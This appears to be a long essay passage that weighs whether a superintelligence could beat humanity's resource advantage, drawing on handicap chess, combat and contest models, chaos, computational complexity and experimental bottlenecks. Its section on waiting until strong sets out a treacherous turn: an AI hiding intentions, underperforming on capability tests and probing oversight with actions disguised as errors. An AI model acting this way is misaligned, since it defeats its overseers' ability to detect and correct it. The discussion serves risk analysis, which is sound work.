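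At queen odds, he planned to keep every piece protected, try nothing clever and exchange pieces whenever he could. He began with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30 per cent. If both sides exchanged all their knights and bishops, he would have 27 against 18, a lead of 50 per cent, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces left to set traps with. At rook odds, the extra rook helped him less than its five points suggest, because a rook starts in the corner and usually joins the game late, and until then he was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms.

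Titotal estimates that a player would need a rating of about 3900 to do as well against full-strength Stockfish as he did when it played without its queen. The missing queen was therefore worth about 2800 rating points to him, multiplying his odds of winning by about ten million.

An extra piece is worth less to a weaker player. titotal quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who also works on chess programs. Kaufman estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the player receiving it is near international master level, the title just below grandmaster. He puts it at about 600 when he gives it to a student rated 1800, and perhaps 50 among average eight-year-olds, who constantly lose pieces by mistake. As a child, titotal often lost to his father despite having an extra queen.

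He concludes that some imbalances of resources are too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome. If so, a less intelligent AI system that cooperates with people might, with enough resources, defeat a far more intelligent one that does not. He also says that we can learn very little from the experiment about how large humanity's advantage would have to be. Still, it is a good answer to arguments from skill alone. If greater skill were enough to guarantee a win, Stockfish would have been as certain to win without its queen as Kasparov would be against a weaker player on equal terms, but it lost nine games out of ten.

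### Engines that allow for mistakes

Chess players soon objected that Stockfish was the wrong engine for this test. Stockfish looks for the move that does best against the best possible reply, which works extremely well from an equal position. But when it is a queen down, every move loses against perfect play, so it tends to choose the one that loses most slowly, even if another move would give a fallible opponent many more chances to go wrong.

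Suppose an engine in this position has two moves. One is a safe exchange of rooks, after which it wins 5 per cent of games. The other sets a trap, after which it wins 40 per cent of games if the opponent misses the trap and 1 per cent if not. An engine that assumes the best reply compares 5 with 1 and exchanges the rooks. But if opponents miss the trap two times in five, setting it wins 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 40 = 16.6 per cent of games. To find the better move, the engine must estimate how often its opponent will miss the trap.

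The volunteers who develop Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network chess engine, tried to supply that estimate. Their first knight-odds version combined an ordinary network with a setting called contempt, which treats the opponent as weaker. The grandmaster David Navara beat it in March 2024 with six wins, two draws and two losses. They then trained a network specially for odds, using games in which the earlier version, a knight down, played an engine that imitated strong human play (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). In December 2024 the specialised version played Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's. It won six games, drew seven and lost one (Leela Chess Zero, 2025, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*).

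In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman puts the number of training games at 100,000 to 500,000, depending on the network. Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of these games, adds in the same discussion that the two sides never swap colours. The network therefore learns to play from behind with one colour and learns how people play with the other.

*Search-contempt* (2025) describes how Leela's odds play improved as it examined more positions, but only up to a point. Beyond that, it came to resemble ordinary engines, which are worse at odds. A long search finds the refutation of each trap, so the engine stops setting traps that a person would have fallen into. The remedy was to freeze the opponent's predicted moves after a fixed amount of search while the engine went on examining its own. This kept the predicted opponent human-like, so extra computation became useful again.

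Leela also avoids exchanges, for the same reason that titotal sought them. One player suggested that this works only because people fall for tricks. Kaufman disagrees in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), saying that against any opponent, it is better to be behind 9 to 8 than 5 to 4. He concedes that the specialised networks probably gain less against traditional engines than against human-like ones.

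### Results against strong players

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, played three matches against these engines. He drew the first, at queen odds, in bullet chess, where each player has a minute or two for the whole game. At knight odds, with three minutes each plus two seconds a move, he lost by 14 to 2. Other players from the world's top 50 had done worse against the same version, scoring 4 per cent in 80 games without a win, as Kaufman reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025). Nakamura also lost the match at rook odds, by 9.5 to 4.5, though he had expected the larger handicap to make more difference.

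In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive fast games in which the chess engine Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) records more than 400 games, mostly against international masters and grandmasters, at three minutes plus one second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated above 2700 at blitz (games of a few minutes each), came out ahead, by 20 to 14, and he had a losing record on his first day. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, and many players failed to win endgames in which they were still a piece ahead. Kaufman then opened a second challenge at odds of two knights, without the extra second a move, because one international master had already beaten Leela convincingly in practice games that included it.

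Human players do much better in longer games. Joel Benjamin, a former United States champion, had an hour plus thirty seconds a move for each of his eight games at knight odds against the engine Leela in January 2025. He won two, lost one and drew five, as Kaufman reported in the discussion *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). A day later, Leela beat Fabiano Caruana, then the world number two, by 8.5 to 0.5 in fast games.

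| Leela starts without | Time for the human | Opponent | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | 14–2 |
| Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Caruana | 8.5–0.5 |
| Knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Benjamin | 3.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 17 players in Jerusalem | 22–9 |
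| Queen, for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Xiong | 14–20 |
| Queen | 1 minute | Players rated over 3000 at this speed on Lichess | 363–83 |

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes the most careful test, held in November 2025. It consisted of 31 games at rook odds, with prize money for wins and draws so that people played seriously. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. It moved at blitz speed on a home computer while playing up to a dozen games at once. Everyone who beat it had an accuracy score of at least 97 per cent on Lichess, the website that hosted the games, and some people lost with scores of 90 to 92 per cent. From these results, the organisers estimated that a fair match with plenty of time would need a human rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds.

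These results overturn titotal's figures, but not his conclusion. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) rated its queen-odds engine between 2000 and 2700, depending on how much time the human has. titotal's Lichess rating in games of moderate length was 1600. Against an opponent rated 2000, the formula gives him about 1 point in 11, whereas he had won 9 games in 10 against Stockfish. The amount of material he needed therefore depended heavily on what the engine was built to do. The gap in ordinary chess skill, which is all the Kasparov argument uses, would not have been enough to predict which result he would get.

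Leela still loses if it gives up enough material. In the comments on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a person who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess describes losing several times at queen odds. He then tried a version in which Leela starts without its bishops and knights, and won after about nine games. This handicap is 12 points instead of 9, but he thinks it helped mainly by leaving the engine fewer possible moves. Late in the game he could check each one and make sure that he was safe. A skilled player needs options to make use of that skill, so taking them away can matter more than the point value of the missing pieces.

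### Time, selection and practice

In Kaufman's *Queen for Knight challenge* thread (2026), the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objects that fast games prove nothing because even good players overlook simple things in them. Kaufman accepts that long games would lower the engine's rating by several hundred points. At rook odds, the Jerusalem organisers put the difference between blitz and long games at about 600 points. It isn't obvious which speed better matches a conflict with an AI system, since people would have time to check their moves in a struggle that lasted months but not in one that lasted minutes.

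Online statistics probably overstate Leela's strength for other reasons too. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who win consistently stop playing or choose a harder handicap, while people who lose find it interesting and continue. Leela replies almost at once, and its opponents tend to speed up too. One commenter reports resigning more readily than usual because the games are unrated and a rematch is always available. The Jerusalem event largely avoids these problems, but its results may understate Leela's strength, because most of the players at rook odds were between 12 and 23, an age at which ratings often lag behind ability.

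The engine's practice matters most for the analogy. Leela learned to play at a material disadvantage over hundreds of thousands of games, against good imitations of its human opponents and under rules that never changed. Before that training, essentially the same engine lost to Navara. Perhaps a more general intelligence would need less practice. Strong grandmasters can set traps for weaker players without having played 100,000 games a piece down, and an AI system trained on human writing starts with a lot of information about how people make mistakes. But even superhuman programs can have blind spots, and amateurs have exploited them to beat such programs at Go.

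### Two models of unequal contests

Military theorists and economists have simple models of contests between a side with more resources and a side with more skill. These models help show which facts would matter, though they are not evidence about AI.

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published the best-known military model during the First World War. Let *A* and *B* be the number of units on each side, and let *a* and *b* be the rate at which one unit on each side destroys enemy units. If every unit can fire at any enemy, the losses are

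d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*.

It follows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the battle, because both terms shrink at the same rate, 2*abAB*. Side *A* therefore wins if *aA*² is larger than *bB*² at the start, a result known as Lanchester's square law. Because numbers are squared and effectiveness is not, a side outnumbered 10 to 1 needs units that are 100 times as effective to break even. If 100 units face 1,000 and each is 400 times as effective, they win with about 87 left.

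If the fighting consists of separate duels, as it might in a narrow pass, the larger side can't use all its numbers at once. *aA* − *bB* then stays constant, which gives the linear law, and the outnumbered side needs to be only 10 times as effective.

The smaller side also needs less of an advantage in effectiveness if it can divide its enemy. Suppose the 1,000 units come in ten groups of 100 that don't help one another. Even under the square law, 100 units can beat the groups one after another if they are a little more than 10 times as effective, because ten times 100² is only a tenth of 1,000². Divisions among opponents therefore matter as much in this model as they did in Mexico, and an AI system would have a much easier task if the countries it faced would not cooperate. People would gain the same advantage if they could find and shut down an AI system's data centres one at a time.

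Economists often use a contest success function, which gives each side a chance of winning instead of a certain result. In a version of the form associated with the economist Gordon Tullock, an AI system with resources *R* faces people with resources *H*, and its chance of winning is

*p* = (*sR*)^*m* / ((*sR*)^*m* + *H*^*m*).

Skill, *s*, is how many times more the system gets out of each unit of resources than people do, and *m* is how reliably the stronger side wins. When *m* is low, luck decides many contests. The table shows the system's chance of winning if it starts with 1 per cent of the resources and people have the other 99.

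| Skill (*s*) | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 91% | 99% |

With 1 per cent of the resources, an AI system needs about a hundredfold advantage in skill to have an even chance, whatever the value of *m*. The more luck affects the outcome, the better the chances of whichever side is weaker overall, whether that is the AI system or people.

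Elo's formula is the same function with *m* = 1, if a player's strength is 10^(rating/400). This lets us convert the Jerusalem organisers' estimate for knight odds into a skill multiplier. If a top engine rated about 3550 plays like a human rated 2600 when it starts without a knight, it has lost about 950 points, so the knight is worth a factor of about 240 in strength. This is rough, because engines and people get their ratings from different pools of opponents.

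Nobody knows what *s* would be for a superintelligence, and it would vary with the task. A system might get thousands of times more than a person out of an hour looking for software errors, but no more out of a truckload of steel. The formula also assumes that skill multiplies resources, so a system with no resources has no chance, however skilled it is. Someone who believes that a superintelligence could win from almost nothing has to reject this assumption, argue that *s* would be enormous, or argue that *R* would not stay small.

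### Waiting until strong

A chess engine has to start from the position it is given, whereas an AI system might choose when to start. A reader of titotal's essay objected that a hostile superintelligence would conceal the fight until its victory was certain, rather than announce itself at its weakest. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates while it is weak and acts against people once it is strong enough.

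Chess also leaves out secret information, new technology and betrayal, all of which titotal expects to favour the more intelligent side. Players also take turns, so an engine that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for each reply, while a fast AI system in the real world could act many times before people responded. But people's advantage in resources could be far larger than a queen. If they discovered the system early, it might face the world's armed forces while still depending on people for electricity and servers. titotal remarks that intelligence would be little help against a missile aimed at those servers.

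Waiting would help a system that is too weak to win now, but it also carries risks. The developers might retrain or replace the system before it acts, rival systems might become stronger, and defences might improve. Suppose the chance of discovery or replacement is 3 per cent a month. The system then has about a 48 per cent chance of lasting two years (0.97^24). If an immediate attempt would succeed 5 per cent of the time and an attempt after two years 60 per cent, waiting raises its overall chance to about 29 per cent. With these invented numbers, waiting is much better than acting immediately, but the system would still probably fail.

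Concealment also restricts what a system can do while it gains strength. To look weak, it has to perform badly at tasks its developers might use to measure its abilities, and obtaining the money, computers or influence it needs can leave traces. It might instead gain these openly by being useful, which seems easier because people would hand them over and it would have to hide only its intentions. But AI systems become good at concealment gradually, so the earliest ones with a motive to hide something would presumably be worse at it than later ones. Their failures would give people some warning, if someone was looking and took the evidence seriously.

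If a superintelligence has to wait to win, its starting position matters, because it must first reach a stronger one. The claim that it would win eventually is much more plausible than the claim that it would win from any starting position. While it waits, people have a chance to stop it by discovering what it is doing or limiting what it can acquire.

### One attempt for each side

Yudkowsky has long argued that people must get the goals of a dangerously capable AI system right on the first critical try. Engineers usually learn from failures, but people may not survive a failure here. An AI system planning a takeover has the same problem. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024), by Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, compares such a system with a red team, people who attack a developer's safeguards to test them, in a passage quoted in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*.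 A red team whose plan fails can learn from the failure and try another. If people catch an AI system trying something, its position probably becomes much worse, and even if they don't, it may keep no memory of the attempt to learn from.

Handicap chess shows how valuable repeated attempts are. titotal won at rook odds only because he could lose dozens of games first. The grandmaster David Paravyan played well over a hundred fast games at knight odds before he won one. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, 50 independent attempts have about a 64 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^50).

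Which side gets more attempts therefore matters a great deal. People can test their defences with red teams and weaker AI systems and repair whatever fails. An AI system could practise in simulations and find out how closely people are watching by taking small actions that look like ordinary errors. There may also be many systems, or many copies of one, and people would have to stop every serious attempt because a single success would be enough for the attackers. However, the attempts would not be independent. An early failure would reveal methods and make people more careful, and copies of one system would tend to make the same mistakes.

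A complicated plan is especially hard to carry out without rehearsal. If a takeover has ten steps that must all work, and each has a 90 per cent chance of working, the plan succeeds only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10). A superintelligence would prepare alternatives in case a step failed, and would be better than people at choosing plans with few steps. To do either well, it would need accurate estimates of how its tools and opponents will behave. Leela could get these estimates by playing more games, but a system planning a takeover would have to get most of them without attempting one.

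## How far can better thinking replace observation and experiment?

A system that cannot rehearse a takeover has to predict how the world would respond to one. How much better it could do this than people depends on headroom, the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Grace guesses that headroom is large in the areas that matter, but she calls its size an open question. It also varies greatly from task to task.

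Some tasks have little headroom because people already do them almost perfectly. No machine can beat a careful player at tic-tac-toe. Grace also mentions forks, which she supposes are already about 95 per cent as good as they can be. A machine might improve them more than twice as fast as human designers do, but it could not make a fork twice as good. Other tasks have little headroom because they quickly become so hard that even an enormous increase in ability brings almost no improvement. Long-range weather forecasting may be one of these.

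There is more room to outperform humans at tasks where people use clumsy methods. Before calculators existed, someone could have guessed that machines would far outdo people at arithmetic, because people can keep only a few digits in mind. There is also a lot of room in competitive tasks, because an advertiser, a lawyer or a general gains from being even slightly better than the opponent, however good both sides already are. But if both sides improve equally, as when prosecutors and defence lawyers both get superhuman help, the results may stay much the same.

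In a struggle for control of the world, a superintelligence would only have to predict events better than its opponents, even if its predictions were poor. But where nobody can predict or compute much, greater intelligence gives little advantage, and the outcome depends more on resources and luck.

### Chaos

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and to which nothing in the future would be uncertain. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) answer that many systems are chaotic, so small uncertainties about them grow exponentially. Knowing the present state of such a system approximately is not enough to predict its distant future, even approximately.

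Suppose that a forecaster's initial error is *δ* and that it grows at a rate *λ*, so that after a time *t* it is *δ*e^(*λt*). The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size *Δ*, which happens at

*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*).

Better measurement makes *δ* smaller, but *T* grows only with the logarithm of the improvement. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds ln(1,000)/*λ*, or about 6.9/*λ*, to the length of the forecast. Another thousandfold improvement adds the same amount.

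In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball bouncing without friction among three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm and at least *L* = 5 cm from the others. Two possible paths a tiny distance *d* apart strike a curved disk at angles that differ by at least *d*/*R*, and reflection doubles the difference. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the paths are at least 2*Ld*/*R* = 5*d* apart, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown about 244 million times, to 2.4 cm, and nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

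In the formula, *λ* is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. In the table, each starting error is a thousand times smaller than the one above it, and each improvement adds only 4.3 bounces.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 |
| 0.0001 mm | 7.6 |
| 0.0000001 mm (about one atom) | 11.9 |

Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from going much further, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

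It can be hard to tell how far ahead a real system can be predicted. Heninger and Johnson say that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when a guess based on historical averages does better. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim (2025), in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, adjusted the starting conditions of an AI weather model until its forecasts fitted what had happened. Its errors at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average, and its forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. They could find these adjustments only in hindsight, and some only made up for faults in the model. Still, the result suggests that poor knowledge of the atmosphere's current state limits forecasts well before chaos makes them impossible. A superintelligence would need better measurements to take advantage of this.

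Readers of the AI Impacts essay objected that an intelligent agent doesn't need to predict chaos if it can avoid or control it. People cope with bad weather largely by preparing for a range of conditions. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball on the flippers and repeatedly send it up the same ramp, which keeps it away from the places where it moves chaotically. One reader added that chaotic systems are unusually easy to steer, because a tiny push at the right moment has large effects. In the 1980s NASA used this sensitivity to send an old satellite, ISEE-3, to a comet with very little fuel.

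This is a good objection, but steering requires more than intelligence. The agent has to keep measuring the system and pushing it, because the effects of a single push soon become as unpredictable as the rest of the system. NASA could do this because it had a radio link and a satellite with thrusters. Another reader pointed out that opponents who react quickly can cancel the pushes, or make themselves unpredictable by basing decisions on random numbers.

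Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour inherently unpredictable, which would make it harder to control a person precisely for a long time. But swindlers can succeed without predicting exactly what each victim will say next week. AI Impacts notes that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course is not. Chaos is therefore a much greater obstacle to a plan that needs one official to make a particular decision on a certain day than to one that approaches ten thousand people and needs fifty to agree.

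### Problems that are too hard to compute

A superintelligence might have all the relevant information and still be unable to work out the answer. Computational complexity theory studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. With the best general method known, each extra city roughly doubles the work in the worst case. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore handle only about ten more cities in the same time (2^10 = 1,024).

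Walsh (2016) argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that even exponential improvement in machines cannot overcome problems like this. Gwern lays out the general argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. It holds that most tasks that matter are hard in this sense, so anyone can solve only small cases of them. The most intelligent agent would therefore solve only slightly larger cases than everyone else and gain only slightly more from them, which would make little difference in the long run.

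Gwern considers nearly every step of this argument questionable or false. The theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while people mostly need good answers in ordinary cases. Programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Engineers can also change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor to guide a robot that sees badly. A small advantage can have large consequences if it wins a contest or compounds over time. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that robots would need only better rules of thumb than ours, rather than perfect methods, to defeat humanity.

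Walsh accepts that rules of thumb often work, but argues that their quality has limits too, and that some problems will defeat even a superhuman system seeking only approximate answers. He is right, but this doesn't tell us whether a takeover would require solving any of those problems. *10 quick takes about AGI* claims that complexity theory has no practical implications for what AI can do. That goes too far, because people deliberately build systems that rely on hard problems. Modern encryption, for example, uses problems that seem to be hard in typical cases as well as in the worst case.

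Gwern replies that attackers rarely need to break the mathematics of encryption. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post, tapped undersea cables, planted weaknesses in software and used legal orders to obtain keys. This supports Gwern's point that a clever opponent looks for an easier route, but several of these routes depended on submarines, agents or the authority of a government. An AI system might find software errors by thinking, but it could not obtain keys by legal order unless people recognised its authority.

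Protein folding shows that a shortcut can replace exact simulation, though the shortcut may depend on many earlier experiments. Ramez Naam, a technology writer whom Gwern criticises, used protein folding as an example of diminishing returns from computing power, since simulating the physics exactly is hopeless for anything large. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a system built by Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most proteins well without simulating how they fold. It had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over roughly five decades.

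### Physics from three frames of video

The best-known argument that a superintelligence would need very little data is Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140 by our standards, the stars begin to flicker in a code that transmits one picture of about four million bits every ten years. The people of this world work out that the pictures show objects in five dimensions, infer much of the physics of that space and conclude that they live in a simulation run by aliens who are not very intelligent. Eventually they break into the aliens' computer network, trick someone into mixing chemicals that assemble themselves into tiny machines, and take over. The takeover happens within three days of their first conversation with the aliens, measured in the aliens' time.

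Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepts that information theory sets a limit, since one bit of data can on average rule out no more than half of the remaining possibilities. But this limit is high, because twenty bits are enough to single out one of a million equally likely theories, and even a small photograph contains millions of bits.

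titotal, who is a computational physicist, replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that nearly all of those bits would be useless for the purpose. A picture taken with the lens cap on is uninformative however many pixels it has. After a few frames show that the apple accelerates steadily, further frames add almost nothing. The video also can't show that masses attract each other. The pull between two apples half a metre apart is a few trillionths of a newton, while a light breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured such a force in 1798 only by building an apparatus for the purpose, with heavy balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out moving air.

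Many theories would explain the falling apple equally well. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might attract everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, so a system that ranked theories by simplicity would place it low. The scene might also obey no physical laws. titotal illustrated the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer-generated.

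Yudkowsky said only that general relativity would be under consideration, perhaps not as the leading theory. That is much more plausible than saying the system would know it was true, but much less useful, because someone designing a weapon or a machine has to know which theory is right. Even in the story, two theories survive after years of work on the first picture. The second picture eliminates one, and the third forces a major revision of the other. Later, the heroes read the aliens' physics papers to learn from their experiments, and they send orders to the aliens' laboratories.

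The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier faced the same problem outside fiction. In 1846 he calculated from irregularities in Uranus's orbit that an unknown planet must be pulling on it, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of where he had predicted. He then explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing another unknown planet, which he called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, but it doesn't exist, and general relativity later explained the irregularity. Le Verrier was equally brilliant both times, but astronomers had to use telescopes to find out which prediction was right.

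titotal admits that a real AI system would have far more to work with than two or three frames. Given enough background knowledge, a very small observation can be enough. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* (2025) gives the example of Trevor Rainbolt, who plays a game in which people guess where a photograph was taken. He has identified Indonesia from a picture of blue sky and Jordan from a piece of pavement, and he can name a country after seeing a photograph for a tenth of a second. If a person can do this, the post argues, we should expect a superintelligence to do things that look impossible to us.

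Commenters replied that the famous clips show only his best guesses and that his skill comes largely from deliberate practice. He needs so little from each new picture because he has already seen an enormous number of others. An AI system trained on humanity's writing and photographs has a similar advantage on any subject that people have recorded well, and it could find connections that no specialist has noticed. The advantage would be much smaller on questions for which nobody has collected data, such as how an untested weapon would behave or what a particular government would do in an unprecedented crisis.

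### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists ask how much extra output a farm or factory would get from one more worker or machine, and what else would have to increase for the addition to be worthwhile. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests asking the same questions about intelligence to identify what limits progress once intelligence is abundant.

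He lists five factors. Processes in the outside world take time, since cells divide and machines run only so fast. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict. People impose constraints through laws, clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits. Finally, physical laws set limits that nobody can break.

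Amodei expects intelligence to find ways round many of these obstacles over time, for example by designing better instruments for collecting data or laboratory tests that replace experiments on animals. He guesses that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. This would transform medicine, but it means that what he describes as a country of geniuses in a data centre would speed up progress only about tenfold.

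The writer Kevin Kelly had made a harsher version of the point in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could discover how the human body works by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. Simulations don't remove the problem, because they run faster than reality only by leaving things out, and someone has to check them against reality to see whether the omissions matter.

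Old data often contain evidence for discoveries that nobody has made yet, as the records of Uranus's orbit did before Le Verrier used them to predict Neptune, so "nothing new" is too strong. But those discoveries eventually run out, and Kelly is right that reading can't replace a measurement nobody has made.

The size of the effect depends on how much of a project is thinking. If thinking takes up a share *f* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

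1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. When thinking takes half the time, even infinitely fast thought only doubles the speed. When it takes 90 per cent, the limit is tenfold. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses the same reasoning about algorithms and about the hardware they run on. The formula assumes that the number of experiments stays the same, though, and a better thinker might need fewer of them.

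Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the industry's research productivity fell eighteenfold, so companies had to spend far more on research to keep up the pace. Thorstad is arguing against explosive self-improvement by AI systems, but the pattern concerns research in general. He thinks it comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so replacing people with AI systems would not remove it.

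His evidence shows that more intelligence would achieve less than its quantity suggests, but not that it would achieve little. The research effort needed to maintain the pace of progress in chips rose eighteenfold over 43 years, doubling about every ten years. If AI systems multiplied that effort by a thousand, or about ten doublings, they could maintain the old pace for another century, or a much faster pace for a shorter time. This assumes that the industry can use the extra effort, which it can't if it is short of factories or test results rather than ideas.

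Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains on measures such as chess ratings, protein prediction and weather forecasting. The linear trend understates the gain in chess, because a steadily rising Elo rating means exponentially growing odds of winning against a fixed opponent. Returns on computing power that look poor on an absolute scale can therefore still be decisive in a contest.

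### Mathematics, forecasting and laboratory work

If experience of the world is the scarce input, AI systems should improve fastest where they need least of it. Mathematics requires no experiments, and a computer can check many answers at once, so a system can practise on a vast number of problems without waiting for anything outside the data centre. Epoch AI, a research institute, launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of research-level mathematics, in July 2025. The best system then solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, 14 months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

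The two scores come from slightly different tests. In June 2026 Epoch replaced the original problems with a corrected set of 43, after finding errors in 42 per cent of problems across all levels of FrontierMath. The change of test can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been unsolvable, the early score on the others would still have been below 10 per cent. The test uses problems whose answers people already know, so it measures the ability to solve hard problems more than to choose important ones.

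Progress in forecasting has been slower. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, scored 0.081 on its ForecastBench test, while the best language model scored 0.101. Extending the trend, the institute expected models to catch up around November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028.

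AI systems built for forecasting have done well in open competition. In the summer of 2025 a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament run by a forecasting website, and an AI system has since won the Cup. We can't infer from first place how much better such a system is than the best people, because a season has only a few dozen questions and, with hundreds of entrants, some will do well by luck.

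The best possible Brier score is also above zero. If an event has a 90 per cent chance of happening on all the evidence anyone could have, a perfect forecaster says 90 per cent and gets an expected score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Nobody knows how much of the superforecasters' 0.081 comes from mistakes and how much from events nobody could have foreseen. If most of it is unavoidable, a superintelligence would beat them by only a modest margin on the same questions. It could still answer far more questions, far sooner, and have that advantage on each one.

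AI has sometimes greatly reduced the number of laboratory experiments needed. The company Chai Discovery reported in 2025 that its Chai-2 system designed antibodies for 52 targets, with at most 20 designs tested for each. About 16 per cent of the designs attached to their target, or roughly one in six, compared with about 0.1 per cent, or one in a thousand, for earlier computational methods. These are the company's own figures, and for half the targets, none of the designs attached. Attaching to a target is only an early step towards a medicine, and its effects on patients would still have to be observed.

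Better thinking replaces fewer experiments where there is less existing data to learn from. Laboratories had already published thousands of antibody structures before Chai-2 designed its own antibodies. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had cut the cost of making proteins outside living cells by 40 per cent, but it did so by choosing more than 36,000 mixtures for an automated laboratory to test over six rounds, using the results of each round to plan the next. Without the laboratory, GPT-5 could have proposed the winning recipe but could not have identified it as better than the others.

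## How fast could a superintelligence act in the physical world?

An AI system with a perfect plan would still need machines or people to carry it out, and today's systems also need people to keep them running. People fuel the power stations that supply the data centres, repair the power lines and replace failed servers. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, has argued that few if any robots have the agility and dexterity for this work. A system that removed people before robots could do it would stop running.

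It would lose its electricity first. Gas-fired power stations need a constant supply through pipelines, and a data centre's backup diesel generators usually have enough fuel for a few days at most. A system that planned ahead might keep some servers running for years with batteries and solar panels, which last for decades.

Broken hardware would become a problem more slowly. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, faults in the processors and their memory caused about half of the 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If all those faults had been permanent and nobody had replaced anything, Meta would have lost 8 or 9 per cent of its processors in a year and half of them in about eight years. Software restarted the training almost every time without help from staff, but it could not replace broken parts.

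New chips are the hardest thing to supply. The most advanced ones require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, each with more than 100,000 parts from a long chain of suppliers. Those suppliers in turn depend on mines, chemical plants and toolmakers. To replace everything people do for it, an AI system would need robots that could run this whole chain, repair one another and build more robots. It could manage with less of this chain, for example by running on old chips or making simpler ones, but it would then have less computing power to outthink people.

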